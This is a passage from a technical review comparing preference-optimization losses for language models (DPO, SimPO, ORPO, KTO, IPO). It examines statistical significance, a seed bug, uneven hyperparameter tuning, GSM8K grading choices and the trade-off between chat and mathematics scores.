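| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | -8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | -11.5 | below 0.0001 |

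A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant, but Li made 19 comparisons with DPO. If all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be 1 - 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5 percent.

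ORPO's lead would be significant if tested alone, but it is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither is a 3.9-point lead for a variant called DPOP. SimPO is the only variant that differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse.

Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point. The advice is reasonable, but the data don't support such a small figure. Failing a strict test with five runs per method is not evidence that two methods perform equally. A variant whose scores varied as much as DPO's would have to lead by about six points to pass. Li states that five seeds give an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference, but ORPO led by four times that much and still failed the test.

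### The seed bug

When researchers fine-tune an existing model, its starting weights are fixed, so the random seed mainly determines the order in which the model sees the training data. Li found that the training code never passed the seed to DistributedSampler, the component of the PyTorch library that shuffles the data and uses seed 0 by default. Runs meant to have different seeds were therefore identical. In the main comparison, DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18 percent with all three seeds.

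Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, with SFT at 54.4 percent, IPO at 52.2, KTO at 51.2, DPO at 49.1 and SimPO at 38.7. Individual scores changed a lot. SimPO scored 43.4 percent before the fix and 36.9, 38.1 and 41.1 in its three new runs. If nothing else changed, data order can shift a SimPO score by more than six points on this task.

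The bug also casts doubt on the 20-variant comparison. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants finished training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests that the five runs were identical. Yet the results show a spread in accuracy for every variant. Identical models should give identical answers here, because Li always took the most probable token, and Li does not explain the spread. The p-values depend on it, so they are less trustworthy too.

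SimPO was still 10.4 points behind DPO in the corrected runs. Li did not rerun ORPO or DPOP, so it is unclear whether their leads over DPO would hold.

The best available estimate of seed variation for the Mistral results is 0.7 points, which Zhou and colleagues measured for DPO's LC win rate. If raw win rates vary by the same amount for both methods, including this variation reduces SimPO's 8.3-point raw lead in Mistral-Base from 5.3 standard errors to about 4.5. Seed variation is therefore unlikely to explain the lead in the SimPO paper.

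Seed differences are a much better explanation for the small gaps that remain after retuning. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about one point. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, less than two points separated DPO from ORPO, IPO and SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B, so a different seed could easily have changed their order.

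Estimates of seed variation from a handful of runs are rough. Li's estimates for DPO on the 1.5B model are 2.3 points in one experiment and 0.6 in the other. On a 3B model, two DPO runs scored 16.5 and 12.4 percent. But a spread of exactly zero is a good reason to check whether the seed has any effect.

### One β for every method

SimPO's poor result probably has more to do with its settings. For the main comparison, Li's appendix lists a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for every method and a β of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, with SimPO's γ at 0.5. SimPO scored almost the same in the experiment with 20 variants, so Li probably used the same values there. Li describes the settings for the variants as each method's published defaults, but a β of 0.1 is well below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO.

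With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, SimPO's target margin is γ/β = 5. To meet it, the chosen response's average log-probability per token has to be 5 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. With β = 2 and the same γ, the target would be 0.25.

Suppose the chosen response is already ahead by 2, which is a very large lead. Under Li's settings the pair still has a weight of 0.57, almost as high as at the start, whereas at a β of 2 its weight would be 0.03. Li's version of SimPO therefore kept training on pairs the model had long since learned, without a reference model to limit how far it changed.

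The β of 0.1 that Li gave both methods suited DPO better than SimPO, because the methods' β values are on different scales. In the mathematics runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO did best at 0.1 and SimPO at 20, which is 200 times the value Li used. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit was measured at a β of 0.1, so it is weak evidence of how SimPO performs as its developers use it.

### SimPO's lead at 7B

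The same settings produced the opposite ranking on Qwen 2.5 7B, which Li trained with LoRA. GSM8K scores depend on how the grading program finds the answer. Strict matching accepts only an answer in the expected format, while flexible matching looks for a number anywhere in the text.

| Method | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
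| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Li's headline result uses strict matching, which puts SimPO two points ahead of DPO. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors on 1,319 problems and, because of the seed bug, comes from effectively one run per method. Flexible matching on the same outputs puts DPO four points ahead of SimPO, which drops to fourth place. SimPO may lose points under flexible matching because its model writes more numbers after giving the answer, in which case strict matching would be the fairer measure.

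Li attributes the reversal between 1.5B and 7B to model size. To check whether LoRA was the cause, Li trained the 3B model with and without it and found little difference. But the strict scores at 3B mostly measure formatting. The untrained 3B model got 62.9 percent with flexible matching and 10.7 percent with strict matching. SimPO trailed DPO by 9.6 points under strict matching and by 2.3 under flexible matching. These runs are weak evidence of how size affects the ranking in mathematics.

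The ranking also did not hold on a second mathematics test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, five of the 1.5B models that Li had trained on GSM8K scored between 26.5 and 27.0 percent, with SimPO slightly ahead of DPO. The same five had spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K. Much of that gap apparently came from how well each model had learned from that particular set of problems.

These results make a method's lead on one model and one benchmark weaker evidence that the method is better in general. They give no reason to prefer DPO or SimPO for training Mistral on UltraFeedback.

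### Comparisons with more tuning

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, also used GSM8K, but searched for settings. They split the written solutions into steps and trained Falcon2-11B, an open model, to prefer each correct step over a copy with random digits. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" might become "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". The chosen and rejected steps are almost the same length, which largely avoids the length differences that hampered DPO in Mistral-Base.

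DPO reached 58.9 percent, compared with 56.4 for IPO, 55.4 for ORPO and 54.6 for KTO. The SFT model scored 55.4, so only DPO and IPO improved on it. SimPO was not in the comparison. DPO's lead over IPO is about 1.3 standard errors, and its lead over KTO about 2.2.

Lahlou and colleagues describe their tuning of each method as extensive, but their appendix shows that they tuned DPO more than the others. For DPO they tuned the learning rate, warm-up, optimizer, number of epochs and β. For IPO and KTO they varied only β and kept the learning rate that had suited DPO. For ORPO they tried three learning rates, 10⁻⁸, 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁶, none of which is in the range that the SimPO paper searched.

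ORPO did best at the lowest of these rates and the lowest weight for its preference term. That run scored within 0.01 points of the SFT model, so the training probably changed the model very little. Lahlou and colleagues seem never to have found a setting at which ORPO worked. They also picked settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which tends to favor the method whose settings were searched most. Uneven tuning seems to have helped DPO here, though it may have hurt DPO in the SimPO paper.

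In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs with Gemma 2B, a small open model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless answers. The team asked the algorithms' developers which settings to search, then gave each algorithm an equal search budget of 27 combinations, from three values for each of three settings.

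A larger Gemma model then compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. DPO won 69 percent of these comparisons on both tasks. IPO matched it on summaries but won only 51 percent on the helpfulness task, while KTO won 57 percent on summaries and 59 percent on helpfulness. With 200 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of almost five points, so DPO's 18-point lead over IPO on helpfulness is clear, but its leads over KTO are just over two standard errors.

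This supports the view that DPO holds up well when every method gets the same number of tries. It has limited bearing on the standard test, though, because Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collects new preferences during training and did not include SimPO or ORPO. DPO did best at the lowest learning rate tested in all three of their experiments, so an even lower one might have helped.

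Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from three kinds of model. They found that the methods often come close to their best performance with only part of the training data, and that they improve results on mathematics problems but help little with complex reasoning. Li points out that they did not repeat runs with different seeds or correct for multiple comparisons, so small differences between methods in their results deserve little weight.

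### What the chat scores leave out

The usual chat benchmarks would not show that a model had become worse at mathematics. After Meng and colleagues released their Llama-3 models, many users told them that the models did worse on other tests. To investigate, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates. MMLU in the table is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
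|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

As LC win rate rose by the first 18.6 points, the GSM8K score fell by 1.5 points. Over the next 9.1 points, GSM8K fell by almost 20 more and MMLU fell by seven. Selecting the best run by AlpacaEval 2 score would therefore have picked the one that lost the most on these two benchmarks.

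Meng and colleagues don't report the same series for DPO, so it is unclear which method offers the better trade-off. At the middle learning rate, SimPO's LC win rate was below the 48.2 percent of the DPO model trained on the same data. That DPO model had also lost mathematical ability. In a separate evaluation with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 54.5 percent on GSM8K and the released SimPO model scored 55.7 percent, compared with 68.7 percent before preference training.

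The same kind of evaluation covers the original four settings, and the GSM8K scores give a very different picture from the chat scores.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

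In the Mistral-Base setup, the model trained with ORPO solved almost twice as many arithmetic problems as those trained with DPO or SimPO, and the KTO model was not far behind. ORPO and KTO had both scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so a reader who saw only those chat results would have ruled out the two methods that left Mistral much better at arithmetic.

Part of the gain from ORPO and KTO may be recovery of points lost during SFT. Lahlou and colleagues measured 38.5 percent for the Mistral-7B base model, also with five worked examples. If the two evaluations are comparable, SFT on UltraChat lowered the model's score by about ten points, KTO restored it, and ORPO raised it a few points above the base model's.

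In Mistral-Base, SimPO scored higher than DPO on chat and lost no more in mathematics. In Mistral-Instruct, DPO kept its starting mathematics score, while SimPO fell five points to the lowest score of all nine methods. SimPO also scored seven points below DPO in mathematics in Llama-3-Base. So how much mathematics performance SimPO loses alongside its chat lead varies with the starting model and the data.

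Meng and colleagues think ORPO keeps its mathematical ability because its loss includes an SFT term. In the two Llama-3 settings, all four methods with such a term scored higher on GSM8K than all five without one, which fits this explanation well. In version 0.2, adding the SFT term to SimPO lowered its LC win rate but raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 percent.

The explanation fits the Mistral results less well. In Mistral-Base, KTO did nearly as well as ORPO without an SFT term, while the older method RRHF fell to 4.8 percent despite having one. In Mistral-Instruct, ORPO lost more than DPO did.

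Some starting models do not show the trade-off. Gemma-2-9B scored 87.4 percent on GSM8K before preference training, 88.5 after DPO and between 87.4 and 88.3 after SimPO at three learning rates, while its LC win rate rose by 17 to 21 points. Meng and colleagues could not explain why Gemma behaves so differently from Llama-3.

Every method improved mathematical ability when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on pairs of mathematical solutions, so the loss functions don't necessarily harm it. The decline more likely comes from chat-focused data and from how far training moves the model. The retuned DPO models are worth testing on mathematics too. They got their higher chat scores with a smaller β, which lets DPO move further from its reference model, and this may have reduced their mathematical ability.
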